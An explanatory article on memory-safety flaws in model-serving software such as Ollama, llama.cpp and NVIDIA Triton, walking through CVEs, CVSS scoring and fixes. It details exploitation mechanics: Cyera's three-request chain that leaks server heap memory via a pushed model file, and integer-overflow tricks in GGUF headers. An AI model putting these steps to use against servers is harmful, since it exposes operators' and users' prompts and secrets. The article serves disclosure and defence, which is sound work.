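# Memory-safety vulnerabilities in machine learning model-serving and quantization software

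## What model servers do and what memory safety means

Memory-safety vulnerabilities in model-serving software arise when a program takes a number from an untrusted file or network message and uses it as a memory size or address without checking it properly. A model server loads a trained machine learning model and answers requests to run it, often over a network. Its inference engine does the computation. Both handle very large blocks of numbers whose sizes and positions come from outside the program, and much of their code is in languages that do not stop a program from reading or writing the wrong memory.

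The security researcher Nathan Keys, in *AI Security at Scale*, lists the fields that matter in a model file: offsets, shapes, block sizes, scale counts and group indices. Each becomes an allocation size, a loop bound or an address. Keys also notes that the checks are harder to write than they look, because every field can be valid on its own while the relation between two fields is wrong. For example, a file might declare a 30-megabyte tensor, which is an ordinary size, but be only one megabyte long.

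### From model file to answer

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Model files store these weights as multi-dimensional arrays called tensors. An operator downloads a model file from a public hub or registry, or a client uploads one through the server's programming interface, so a stranger may have written it.

Loading starts with the header. In GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp, Ollama and related programs use, the header gives the number of tensors and, for each one, a name, its dimensions, its number type and an offset, meaning the distance from the start of the data to that tensor. The loader works out the rest. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,777,216 elements and fills 33,554,432 bytes. Before touching any of them, a careful loader tests that

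offset + size ≤ length of the data

and that neither the multiplication nor the addition has gone wrong along the way. A loader without this test can go on to process bytes that the file never contained.

Some servers then quantize the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. One model tested in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) has about 9 billion weights and takes up 5.6 gigabytes at roughly four to five bits per weight; at 16 bits it would need about 18 gigabytes. A quantizer typically works through each tensor in small blocks and stores a scale for each block next to the quantized numbers. The inference engine expands these numbers during computation, so it and the quantizer both depend on the same element counts, block sizes and scale counts.

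After that the server can take requests. Ibrahim and colleagues trace a request from a desktop program such as LM Studio or Ollama down to llama.cpp. The server parses the message, fits the user's text into a chat template (the pattern of markers the model expects) and splits the result into tokens, which are integer codes for pieces of words. The engine uses each token as an index into a table of weights, runs the layers of the model, keeps intermediate results in the KV cache, and picks the next token, repeating until the answer is complete. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the prompt ends up in more than one place. Several components make their own copies, so a server's memory holds pieces of users' requests as well as weights, and a read that runs past the end of its buffer may expose them.

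### The main programs and their languages

Most of these programs have two layers. Python or Go code deals with files, network requests and scheduling. C, C++ or GPU code does the arithmetic, because it is far faster.

| Program | What it does | Outer layer | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Inference engine for GGUF models on ordinary computers and GPUs, with its own small web server | C++ | C, C++ and GPU code |
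| Ollama | Model server that downloads, stores, quantizes and runs models, mainly on personal machines | Go | C and C++, largely from the llama.cpp project |
| vLLM | Inference engine and server for many simultaneous users on GPUs | Python | C++ and GPU code |
| SGLang | Inference engine and server with the same job as vLLM, designed to reuse work between requests that share text | Python | C++ and GPU code |
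| NVIDIA Triton | General model server that hands each model to a plug-in "backend" such as PyTorch or ONNX | C++ | C++, Python and GPU code, depending on the backend |

Two unrelated projects are named Triton. NVIDIA Triton is a server. The Triton language, which vLLM and SGLang both use, is a Python-like language for writing GPU code.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added an AI category in 2025, and two of these programs, Ollama and NVIDIA Triton, were among its six targets. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz write in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that their team at the security company FuzzingLabs started with Ollama because it mixes Go and C, and with Triton because it loads model files it did not create, accepts requests over a network, and has several backends that validate input differently.

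### Kinds of memory error

While it runs, a program requests space from a region of memory called the heap. Each request returns a block of a certain size, and the blocks that hold a model's weights, a user's prompt and a password may lie side by side. In C and C++ a reference to a block is just an address. The language does not compare that address with the block's limits when the program uses it, which leaves room for several mistakes:

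- An out-of-bounds read takes data from outside the space set aside for it: a file supplies 1,000 bytes of weights, its header gives the size as 1,000,000, and the program copies 1,000,000.
- An out-of-bounds write puts data outside that space: the program copies a 300-character tensor name into a 64-byte field.
- A use-after-free touches memory that the program has already released: a user cancels a request, the server frees its buffer, and another thread keeps reading the buffer after it has gone to somebody else's request.
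- An uninitialized read uses space that the program reserved but never filled: the server reserves one megabyte, the file supplies half of that, and the other half still holds whatever was there before.
- An integer overflow is a calculation whose result is too large for its number type and wraps round: in 32 bits, 65,536 × 65,537 comes out as 65,536 instead of about 4.3 billion.

An integer overflow causes a memory error only when the program later uses the wrong result. The program might reserve 65,536 bytes and then write 4.3 billion, or a size check might pass because the wrong number is small. Negative numbers cause similar errors. MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a function that checks only whether an index is below the maximum. An index of −1 passes, and the program reads memory from before the start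 of the array.

### What an attacker gains from a read and from a write

An out-of-bounds read can reveal keys, personal data and memory addresses, and it can crash the program if it reaches memory that the operating system has not made available. The best-known example MITRE lists is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that its developers fixed in 2014. Attackers exploited it by sending a message that overstated the length of its contents, and the server replied with that many bytes of its memory.

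To steal data through an out-of-bounds read, an attacker needs a way to get the bytes back. If the program discards them, the read reveals nothing, though it may still cause a crash. Heartbleed returned the bytes in the reply to the attacker's message, while the Ollama quantization flaw, CVE-2026-7482, wrote them into a new model file. Ollama's developers fixed that flaw in version 0.17.1.

Out-of-bounds writes are usually worse. According to MITRE's *CWE-787*, an attacker may overwrite control data such as a return address, the stored location where a program continues when a function ends. The attacker can then choose where the program continues. Overwriting an ordinary variable, such as one that records whether a user has logged in, can also be enough for an attack.

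To redirect a program, an attacker also has to know where useful code lies. Operating systems make this hard with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads the program and its libraries at different random positions each time. Because a library moves as one block, the distances between its functions stay the same, and a single leaked address reveals the positions of all the others. A read flaw that exposes no sensitive data can therefore still supply the address an attacker needs to run code. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found such a leak in NVIDIA Triton, where loading a malicious PyTorch model exposed addresses from the standard C library and let them locate the whole library. They mention no attacks that used the leak and give no CVE number for it, so it is hard to tell whether it has been patched. It may be among the 22 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA published in two waves in August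 and September 2025.

### Why a memory-safe language does not settle the matter

A memory-safe language performs these checks automatically. A Go slice, which is a view of an array, stores its own length, and a program that tries to read element 1,000 of a 500-element slice stops with an error. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists Go, Python and Rust among such languages and attributes their safety to bounds checks and automatic memory management. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls adopting memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw.

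That is probably right for code that stays inside the safe language, but none of the five programs above does. When vLLM's Python code calls a compiled GPU routine on an array, it passes an address and some sizes, and Python checks nothing after that point. MITRE warns that a language's interface to native code can overflow even when the language itself is safe in theory.

In one example, about four weeks before the Berlin contest, the FuzzingLabs team found that Ollama's memory-safe Go code accepted overlong metadata fields from model files and passed them to the C++ engine, which copied them into a fixed-size heap buffer without checking their length. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz believed an attacker could use the overflow to run code, but Ollama's developers removed it without announcement in a large rewrite two weeks before the contest. The pair mention no attacks that used it.

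Memory-safe languages also provide ways to bypass their protections. Go's `unsafe.Slice` function builds a slice from an address and a length the programmer supplies. Go then checks each access against that length, even if it is wrong. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) traces a leak in Ollama's quantizer to this function, where the length came from an element count in the uploaded file's header. MITRE lists Go, C and C++ among the languages in which out-of-bounds reads occur.

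### Pickle files and other flaws that are not memory errors

Some model files can run an attacker's code without a memory error. PyTorch's `.pt` and `.pth` files use pickle, Python's standard module for saving objects (The Hacker News, 2026). A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one kind of instruction calls a function named in the file. Unless the loader restricts which functions it will call, a hostile file can run commands when someone opens it. Security engineers call this unsafe deserialization.

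Pickle also needs a different remedy. Bounds checks don't stop a malicious pickle file, because every memory access is correct. The remedy is either a loader that refuses to call arbitrary functions, which PyTorch made the default in 2025, or a format that has no instructions for calling them. GGUF and safetensors are such formats. Their tensor data is only numbers with a description, and a file can take over the loader only if the loader has a bug. Moving from pickle to GGUF therefore removes a danger built into pickle's design, but parser bugs remain a risk.

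Command injection is also easy to confuse with memory errors, because both can begin with a model-load request. NVIDIA Triton used to insert a model's name into a shell command without sanitizing it, so an attacker could run commands on the host by crafting the name. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, who demonstrated it at a contest in Berlin, report no use outside the contest.

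### How to read a CVE record

A CVE identifier is a public number for one software vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software makers, researchers and national response teams, assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), they should assign one whether or not a fix exists, so having a number doesn't indicate whether there is a patch. An integer overflow and a buffer overflow that happens only because of it count as one vulnerability. Products that are vulnerable because they share code also share one number. Because so much software includes llama.cpp, searching for flaws under the name of an installed program may miss those recorded under llama.cpp.

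CVE-2026-7482, the Ollama flaw, shows what a record contains. The copy at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, names Echo as the assigner and credits two researchers at the company Cyera. It lists the affected versions (everything before 0.17.1), the weakness type (CWE-125), links to the fix, and advice for people who cannot upgrade yet. The flaw became public on 25 February 2026, but Echo published the record only on 4 May, so for almost ten weeks, scanners that match software against CVE records had no record of it to match.

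heise online's *CVEs* explains that CISA adds its own part to a record and may not change the assigner's part. For this flaw, CISA entered "Exploitation: none" about 70 minutes after publication, so the entry is weak evidence about whether the flaw was exploited later.

Two CVE identifiers can also refer to what looks like a single fault. The April 2026 CERT note on CVE-2026-5757 offers no patch because the center had not been able to reach Ollama. The record for CVE-2026-7482, however, describes a new length check at what appears to be the same place in the quantizer. Neither document mentions the other, so someone who read only the note would have concluded that no fix existed.

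### How to read a CVSS score

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the bands for versions 3 and 4.0: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The score comes with a string of abbreviations that is often more useful than the number. The version 3.1 string for CVE-2026-7482 has eight parts, each with an abbreviated metric name and a one-letter value.

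The attack works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and needs no account (PR:N) and no action by another user (UI:N). Its effects stay within the vulnerable component's own security scope (S:U). The harm to confidentiality is high (C:H), to integrity none (I:N), and to availability high (A:H). Version 3.1 turns each letter into a weight. High harm counts 0.56 and none counts 0, which gives

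impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56)] ≈ 5.18

The first four letters give 3.89 for ease of attack. The sum is 9.07, which the standard rounds up to 9.1, critical.

Changing a single letter in a CVSS vector can move a flaw into another severity band. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* also shows 9.1, marked as preliminary, but the company argues in its written statement that the harm to availability is low. With A:L, the same formula gives 8.2, which is high rather than critical. The attack route matters even more for model files. If the attacker has to persuade a user to open the file locally, the vector includes AV:L and UI:R, and an otherwise identical read scores 7.1. Parser flaws in desktop tools therefore tend to score lower than the same flaws behind a network interface. Scores are also hard to interpret without a version number, because version 4.0 replaces the formula with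 a table based on expert rankings and rates the Ollama flaw 8.8, which is high rather than critical.

The score also does not reflect how most people run the software. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, yet its flaw is rated as exploitable over a network (AV:N). This is because FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, requires assessors to assume any particular configuration that an attack needs. NVD warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk. A separate forecast in the GCVE copy, called EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 10 May 2026, the estimate for this flaw was about 0.1%.

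Readers can no longer count on a second score either. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add its own score to every record. Submissions of new CVEs grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, announced that it would stop routinely scoring flaws that the assigner had already scored (NIST, 2026). Red Hat's comparison for CVE-2026-7482 lists the NVD score as "N/A".

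## Out-of-bounds reads during quantization: the Ollama flaw

Ollama versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, in how they convert an uploaded model to another number format. They take the number of weights from the file's header without checking it against the amount of data supplied. How many bytes the weights should fill depends on the format, so this section first explains the arithmetic of quantization.

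### Block quantization and the size of a tensor

Weights usually start out as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, which GGUF labels F16 and F32. To convert them to the Q8_0 format, a quantizer processes them in blocks of 32. It finds the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 127 to get a scale. Then it divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which fits into one byte. If the largest weight is 0.508, the scale is 0.004 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 25. The inference engine later multiplies 25 by 0.004 to get 0.1 back. A weight of 0.0013 becomes 0, so its original value can't be recovered.

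The finished block has 32 one-byte integers and a two-byte scale, 34 bytes in all. Q4_0 works in much the same way but with 4 bits per weight, so its 32 weights take 16 bytes and the scale brings the block to 18. For any of these formats,

bytes = (elements / block size) × bytes per block

where the number of elements is the product of the tensor's dimensions. F16 and F32 fit the formula too, with a block size of one. The last column below gives the result for a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

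| Format | Weights per block | Bytes per block | Bits per weight | Bytes for 16,777,216 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F32 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 67,108,864 |
| F16 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 33,554,432 |
| Q8_0 | 32 | 34 | 8.5 | 17,825,792 |
| Q4_0 | 32 | 18 | 4.5 | 9,437,184 |

Before quantizing a tensor, Ollama checks whether its first dimension is a multiple of the output format's block size. If it isn't, Ollama picks a format with smaller blocks, and if that fails too, it falls back to F16, which can hold a tensor of any shape. The quantizer therefore checked the tensor's shape against the output format, but never against the input file.

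To check the input file, a loader has to use the size formula in its bounds test:

offset + (elements / block size) × bytes per block ≤ length of the data supplied

### An example with the bytes counted

Suppose a header describes a tensor of 1,048,576 F16 numbers. The tensor should fill 2,097,152 bytes (2 MiB) according to the formula, but the file ends 32 bytes after the tensor's starting point, which is only enough for 16 numbers.

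If the file contains only 16 two-byte numbers but the program converts 1,048,576, it reads the other 1,048,560 from whatever follows the buffer in memory. Those 2,097,120 bytes are more than 99.99% of what it reads.

The first 480 bytes after the data are probably zeros, and therefore worthless, because Go's standard function for reading to the end of a file started with a 512-byte buffer in the Go versions of that time. Other objects on the heap come next, including some that the program has released but not yet overwritten.

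### From the upload to the over-read

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), the report by Cyera, which found and nicknamed the flaw, describes an attack in three requests. The first uploads a model file. The second asks the server to create a model from that file in a different number format. The third tells the server to upload ("push") the new model to a registry the attacker runs. Ollama requires no password for any of these requests.

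Ollama ran some checks on the uploaded file and the new model, but these did not cover the numbers in the file's header. The upload request includes a SHA-256 digest, a kind of fingerprint of the file, but the attacker computes it from the malicious file, so a match shows only that the file arrived intact. The function that creates models verified that the new model's name was valid, that the uploaded file existed and that its path stayed inside the permitted folder.

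Ollama then converts the model if the request names a target format, the file is GGUF and its present format differs from the target. It always goes through F32 on the way. This keeps the code small: with ten formats, two routines per format make twenty, whereas direct conversion between every pair would take ninety. A function called `WriteTo` handles each tensor. In the Ollama code from before the fix, it proceeds as follows:

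1. It works out the tensor's declared size in bytes and opens a window of that size on the file, starting at the declared offset.
2. If the tensor already has the right number type, it copies the window to the new model file and is done.
3. Otherwise it reads the window into a buffer on the heap.
4. It turns the buffer into a list of 32-bit numbers, using the declared element count.
5. It quantizes the list to the target format and writes the result to the new model file.

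The mistake lies between steps 3 and 4. Go's reading function treats the end of a file as a normal place to stop, so in the example it returns 32 bytes and no error. The program could compare the 32 bytes in the buffer with the 2,097,152 it tried to read, but it continues without checking. The same file is harmless in step 2 because a plain copy stops at the end of the file.

Step 4 has two possible routes. If the source numbers are F32, they need no conversion, and the program calls `unsafe.Slice` to treat the buffer as a list of 32-bit numbers. The function doesn't check the declared count against the buffer's size. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) note describes this route.

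For any other source type, the program calls `ConvertToF32`, which passes the buffer's address and the element count to a compiled C routine. For F16, the route Cyera used, the routine loops until it reaches the count, reading two bytes and writing four each time. Go's bounds checks have no effect there because the loop is C code. Cyera attributes the failure of Go's protections to the language's `unsafe` package, but that is only part of the explanation, because `unsafe.Slice` never runs on the F16 route.

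On the F32 route, the program takes the address of the first byte in the tensor's data buffer. Go automatically checks that this byte exists but doesn't check the rest, so it raises an error only if the file supplies no data at all for the tensor.

### Whether the leaked bytes survive the conversion

Quantization applies arithmetic meant for weights to this memory before the attacker can see any of it. Whether the data is still readable depends on the source and target formats.

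The F16 loop reads every pair of bytes as one number. For example, the two characters "Hi" have the same bytes as the F16 number 2,704. F32 can represent every F16 number exactly, so the loop writes 2,704 in four bytes, and converting it back to F16 recovers "Hi". If F32 is also the target format, step 5 makes no further changes, which is why Cyera chose this combination. In the worked example, the new tensor would take up 4 MiB, of which only the first 64 bytes come from the uploaded file.

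Conversion alters a few byte pairs. F16 reserves 1,022 of its 65,536 bit patterns for signalling not-a-number values, and processors usually flip one bit when they convert these. A closing brace in the second position of a pair, for example, would come back as an unprintable character, which would only slightly hinder someone reading stolen prompts.

Quantized target formats do much more damage to the leaked data. Q8_0 shrinks 32 pairs of characters from 64 bytes to 34, so at most 53% of the information can survive. In Q4_0, at most 28% can. Suppose "Hi", which is 2,704 when read as an F16 number, falls in a Q8_0 block whose largest number is 7,608 (the characters "no"). The block's scale is about 59.9, so 2,704 is stored as 45. Multiplying back gives about 2,696, and the nearest F16 number decodes to "Di". A pair that ends in a digit or a space represents a much smaller number, which rounds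 to zero in this block. Cyera calls the output of lossy formats unreadable. That looks about right for keys and passwords, though fragments of ordinary words could survive in Q8_0.

The `unsafe.Slice` route can't return an exact copy. When both source and target are F32, the program makes the plain copy in step 2 and reads nothing out of bounds, and every other target has fewer bits per number than F32. Leaking an exact copy therefore requires the C loop, which CERT/CC's note does not mention.

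### How the data leaves the server

After step 5, the leaked bytes are in a model file on the server's disk, and a remote attacker can use Ollama's push feature to retrieve them. An Ollama model name can begin with a registry address. When a client requests a push, the server checks that it has a model with that name, then uploads it to whichever host the name contains.

Cyera found that a client could give such a name to a model built from an uploaded file. The attacker's machine only has to follow the protocol Ollama uses with registries. In Cyera's test, three people were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model on the same server, and the file that reached the receiving machine contained user prompts, system prompts and environment variables.

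### How much memory one read can reach

Cyera writes in its report's summary that attackers can leak "the entire Ollama process memory", and later that they can extract the "entire heap memory". The heap is only part of a process's memory, and the mechanism does not support either claim for a single attack.

The loop starts at the buffer and reads towards higher addresses, so it misses everything below the buffer. It also reads one unbroken stretch, while a process's memory is divided into regions with gaps between them. Go's heap, the C code's heap, thread stacks and libraries are in separate regions. If the loop reaches an address in a gap, the operating system normally kills the process. The crash leaves the new model file unfinished, and the attacker gets no data.

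OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), a copy of the reviewed entry in the Go project's vulnerability database, also mentions a crash as the only consequence. A crash can happen when a read goes on too long, but someone who read only that entry would badly underrate the flaw.

Longer reads also need more memory, because `ConvertToF32` reserves an output buffer for the declared number of elements before the loop starts (Hartmann, 2026, *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*). To read one gigabyte as F16, the server must allocate two gigabytes for the result.

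Ollama runs the model in a child process with separate memory, so an out-of-bounds read in the main server can't reach much of the data an operator might worry about, such as the KV cache. But prompts pass through the main server on their way to the model.

Cyera demonstrated a smaller leak than the summary suggests, but still a serious one. Its file declared one million elements, so the server read about 2 megabytes, which was enough to find other people's prompts. Environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, were also within reach because Go copies them to its heap when a program starts. An attacker can repeat the procedure, and each new buffer may land in a different place, surrounded by data that changes as people use the server. Many attempts could plausibly expose a large part of the Go heap. Hartmann repeats the claim about the entire process memory, but neither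 report shows a complete copy, so a series of samples is a better basis for estimating the damage.

### The fix in version 0.17.1

Bruce MacDonald committed the fix to Ollama on 24 February 2026 as pull request 14406. According to the commit message, Ollama now checks during quantization that each tensor's size matches the size implied by its shape. GitLab's advisory database links the pull request to CVE-2026-7482 and release 0.17.1. According to Cyera, the new check compares element counts with actual buffer sizes before any conversion loop runs. In the worked example, the shape calls for 2,097,152 bytes but the buffer holds 32, so the server would not convert the tensor.

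Ollama probably now checks the declared sizes twice, against the file's length when it first reads the header and against the buffer before conversion. OSV lists both `WriteTo` and the decoder that reads the GGUF header as affected, and the record for CVE-2026-7482 names the source files for both stages. The earlier check would be more valuable because it would protect any code that uses the tensor later, not just the quantizer.

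The commit message contains nothing about pushing. Presumably a server will still push a model to any registry that the model's name points to, so if another flaw put memory contents into a model file, an attacker could extract them by having the server push that model.

Anyone running version 0.17.0 or earlier needs to upgrade, although, as Hartmann points out, the release notes for 0.17.1 describe only new features. The listing for k4w-wak's *ollama-silent-patches* (2026), a collection on Ollama's unannounced fixes, shows two public exploit programs for this flaw from 5 and 7 May 2026, so attackers would not have to write their own. None of the advisories discussed here reports an attack on a real server.

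### CVE-2026-5757: the same flaw or another one

Jeremy Brown, a researcher using AI tools to look for vulnerabilities, also found an out-of-bounds read in Ollama's quantizer. The CERT Coordination Center published it in April 2026 as CVE-2026-5757. The two descriptions overlap a great deal.

| | CVE-2026-7482 | CVE-2026-5757 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Cyera | Jeremy Brown |
| Value that Ollama trusts | Element count from the header | Element count from the header |
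| Route described | C conversion loop | `unsafe.Slice` |
| Way out for the data | Push to the attacker's registry | Push to the attacker's registry |
| Weakness types | Out-of-bounds read | Out-of-bounds read, use-after-free, missing authentication |
| Versions listed as affected | All before 0.17.1 | 0.13.5 |
| Fixed version listed | 0.17.1 | None |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.1 | 7.5 |

The scores differ only because the assessors rated the risk of crashes differently. In the CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2026-5757* (2026), CISA rated the harm to availability as none, while the assessors of CVE-2026-7482 rated it high. High seems the better rating for both, since either read can reach unmapped memory and cause a crash.

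More importantly, CERT/CC calls its flaw an out-of-bounds "read/write" and warns that an attacker might take over the whole system. If an attacker could write outside a buffer, CVE-2026-5757 would be the more dangerous of the two. The Ollama code gives little support for an out-of-bounds write. On the F16 route, the output buffer has room for the full declared count, so the loop reads out of bounds but writes within bounds. On the F32 route, `unsafe.Slice` copies nothing. A write error could still exist in the final quantization step, which also receives the declared shape, but neither the note nor the record identifies one.

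The note's wording suggests a simpler explanation. It describes the server reading past the buffer and then writing the leaked data into a new model layer, which is an ordinary file write. The official record is consistent with this, since it lists no out-of-bounds write and CISA rated the integrity impact as none. The record's use-after-free label is harder to account for, and the record doesn't explain it. The label may refer to freed objects that an over-read picks up along with live ones.

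CVE-2026-5757 probably describes the same missing check, but in the other branch of the code. Both branches start from the same buffer and the same unchecked count, so a single comparison before the code branches prevents both out-of-bounds reads. The dates also fit, since CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February 2026, a week after Cyera's report and about two weeks before the fix. Pull request 14406 is also the only change in Ollama's commit history for the quantizer's source file, which runs from May 2025 to early April 2026, that concerns whether a tensor's size is valid.

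If that is right, version 0.17.1 fixes both, but no one in a position to confirm this has done so publicly. CERT/CC's machine-readable copy of the note shows only one revision, dated the day of publication. Borecraft, a site that published a guide to the Ollama flaws in May, noted that neither CERT/CC nor Ollama had said whether the new bounds check covers Brown's report. Running Brown's test file against version 0.17.1 would probably settle the question.

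The databases are misleading about which versions are affected. The official record of CVE-2026-5757 came out on 26 June, four months after the fix, and lists only version 0.13.5, apparently the one that Brown tested. NVD extends this to all versions up to 0.13.5, according to the copy in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757*. Taken literally, that range would exclude versions 0.14.0 to 0.17.0, all of which CVE-2026-7482 affects. Other trackers have no fixed version to record, so patched versions still appear vulnerable. Sharma's ticket for the Fedora Linux package, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (2026), was still unresolved in mid-August. On 7 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) still showed no fixed version, no public exploit code and no known attacks.

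A scanner may therefore still report CVE-2026-5757 on a server that has had the relevant check since February. Operators concerned about the remaining doubt can still follow CERT/CC's interim advice after upgrading, which is to disable model uploads or restrict them to trusted users, and to accept only models whose source they can verify.

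## Integer overflows and missing checks in model-file parsers

Ollama's quantizer never checked a tensor's declared size against the amount of data it had. llama.cpp's GGUF parser often did make such checks, but in several cases the size had already wrapped around to a small number before the check.

### How a size check passes on a wrong number

An 8-bit number can hold values from 0 to 255. Suppose a parser stores sizes in 8 bits and a file's header specifies 17 records of 16 bytes each. The records need 272 bytes, which doesn't fit in 8 bits, so the multiplication gives 272 − 256 = 16. The parser checks that this size is no more than 200, and the check passes, so it reserves 16 bytes. Then it copies all 17 records. The first fills the buffer and the other 16 overwrite the next 256 bytes of the heap.

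The parser could avoid this overflow by dividing instead of multiplying, because dividing one positive whole number by another never gives a result too large for its type. The limit divided by the record size is 200 / 16, which rounds down to 12. The file's record count is 17, which is more than 12, so the parser would reject the file.

On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap at 2^64 bytes, about 18 exabytes, which is far larger than any model. But GGUF stores its counts and dimensions as 64-bit numbers, so a file of a few hundred bytes can declare a tensor of that size. For example, 2^60 + 1 records of 16 bytes each take up 2^64 + 16 bytes, which wraps to 16.

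Writing 18 exabytes would soon reach unmapped memory and crash the program. But a parser copying data from a file may stop much earlier, at the end of the file, so whoever wrote the file can control the contents and length of the overflow.

### The first GGUF fixes, in January 2024

The early GGUF parser multiplied counts from the file by record sizes with almost no checks. Neil Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes five heap overflows, each of which could be triggered by a single bad number, that the data company Databricks reported to the maintainers.

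| CVE | Number taken from the file | Memory reserved |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-25664 | Metadata entries | count × 48 bytes |
| CVE-2024-25665 | Length of a string | length + 1 byte |
| CVE-2024-25666 | Tensors | count × 88 bytes |
| CVE-2024-25667 | Elements in an array | count × element size |
| CVE-2024-25668 | Strings in an array | count × 16 bytes |

The string overflow came from addition alone. When a file declared the largest 64-bit number as a string's length, the parser added 1 and got 0. It then requested zero bytes, received the smallest block the heap allocates, and tried to read the full declared length into it. Archibald also found that the parser looked up element sizes in a table using an unchecked index from the file, so a bad index could return an arbitrary size.

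Databricks reported the flaws on 23 January 2024, and the maintainers merged patches six days later. Cisco's security research group, Talos, independently found the overflows in the tensor count and in string arrays. The string-array overflow therefore has a second CVE number, and Talos describes it in *CVE-2024-21825*. Talos wrote to the project on the day the patch came out and received no reply, but confirmed that the patch worked. Neither Databricks nor Talos mentions any attacks that used the flaws.

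The maintainers titled their commit *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows*. Two years later they released another fix with nearly the same title.

### CVE-2025-53630: adding up the tensors

After reading all the tensor descriptions, llama.cpp's parser adds up the tensors' sizes, rounding each one up to a multiple of the file's alignment value (usually 32 bytes). It also checks that each tensor's offset equals the total so far, so that the tensors lie end to end. Before July 2025, it did not check whether the total had overflowed.

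Suppose a file declares two tensors that together need 2^64 + 1,024 bytes. The total wraps to 1,024, so the parser reserves a buffer of only 1,024 bytes. It then locates each tensor by adding its offset to the start of the buffer. If the first tensor is 15 exabytes long, the second begins 15 exabytes past the start of the buffer. The second tensor's offset passes the check because the running total had not yet wrapped when the parser reached that tensor.

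The miscalculation gives the program a wrong address for the second tensor. The out-of-bounds access happens only later, when the program reads the tensor for inference or writes to it. In one test, a small program crashed when it tried to print the tensor's numbers, because the address was not mapped to any memory.

llama.cpp numbers its builds instead of using ordinary version numbers. Mend.io's entry, *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), gives b5854 as the fixed build, and Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists fixed packages too. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) shows a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.9, while Mend.io shows 9.3. The lower score includes an adjustment for the fact that only demonstration code was public.

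### CVE-2026-27940: the total plus the records

The 2025 fix made the parser reject a total that wraps, but a total just below 2^64 still passed. The parser then calculated `mem_size`, the size of a memory block that holds all the tensor data plus a fixed-size record describing each tensor. Adding the records could push this size past 2^64. In the 8-bit example, 250 bytes of data pass the new check, but another 10 bytes for records bring the sum to 260, which wraps to 4.

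The parser reserved this much smaller buffer and read the file's data into it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), the read wrote at least 528 bytes of attacker-controlled data past the end of the buffer. The out-of-bounds write therefore happens while the model is loading, before anyone uses it. NVD calls the flaw a bypass of the fix for CVE-2025-53630.

OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) nevertheless lists a CVSS 3.1 score of only 7.8 for the flaw. The assessors assumed someone opens the file locally, whereas they had scored the 2025 flaw as a network attack.

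The llama.cpp maintainers fixed CVE-2026-27940 in build b8146. OpenCVE (2026) lists no known exploitation and estimates the chance of exploitation at below 1%. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) still marks the llama.cpp packages in releases 26.04 and 26.10 as "Needs evaluation", so people who installed llama.cpp from those packages can't assume they have the fix.

### CVE-2026-33298: the size of a single tensor

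The third flaw is in `ggml_nbytes`, which calculates how many bytes a tensor fills. The function starts with the size of one element. For each dimension, it then adds the stride (the distance in bytes from one entry to the next along that dimension) multiplied by one less than the number of entries.

llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) works through a tensor of four-byte numbers. Its first two dimensions are 1,024 each and its third is 2^42 + 1. The strides are 4 bytes, 4,096 bytes and 2^22 bytes, which gives

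4 + (1,023 × 4) + (1,023 × 4,096) + (2^42 × 2^22) = 4,194,304 + 2^64

The last term wraps to zero, so the program reserves only 4,194,304 bytes (4 MiB) for a tensor that should take up about 18 exabytes. When it later processes the tensor using the declared dimensions, it goes past the end of the buffer. The advisory reports a crash and possible code execution.

The loader did check these dimensions, but it counted elements rather than bytes. It required fewer than 2^63 elements, and this tensor has about 2^62. That check would have been sufficient for one-byte elements, but this tensor's four-byte elements bring its size to about 2^64 bytes. The advisory suggests rejecting a tensor if its element count exceeds the largest possible size divided by the bytes per element.

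Build b7824 contains the fix. The advisory lists only builds before b7437 as affected, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists all builds before b7824. The wider range is safer to use. In the same record, CISA notes that demonstration code exists but notes no attacks.

### Why one fix left others exposed

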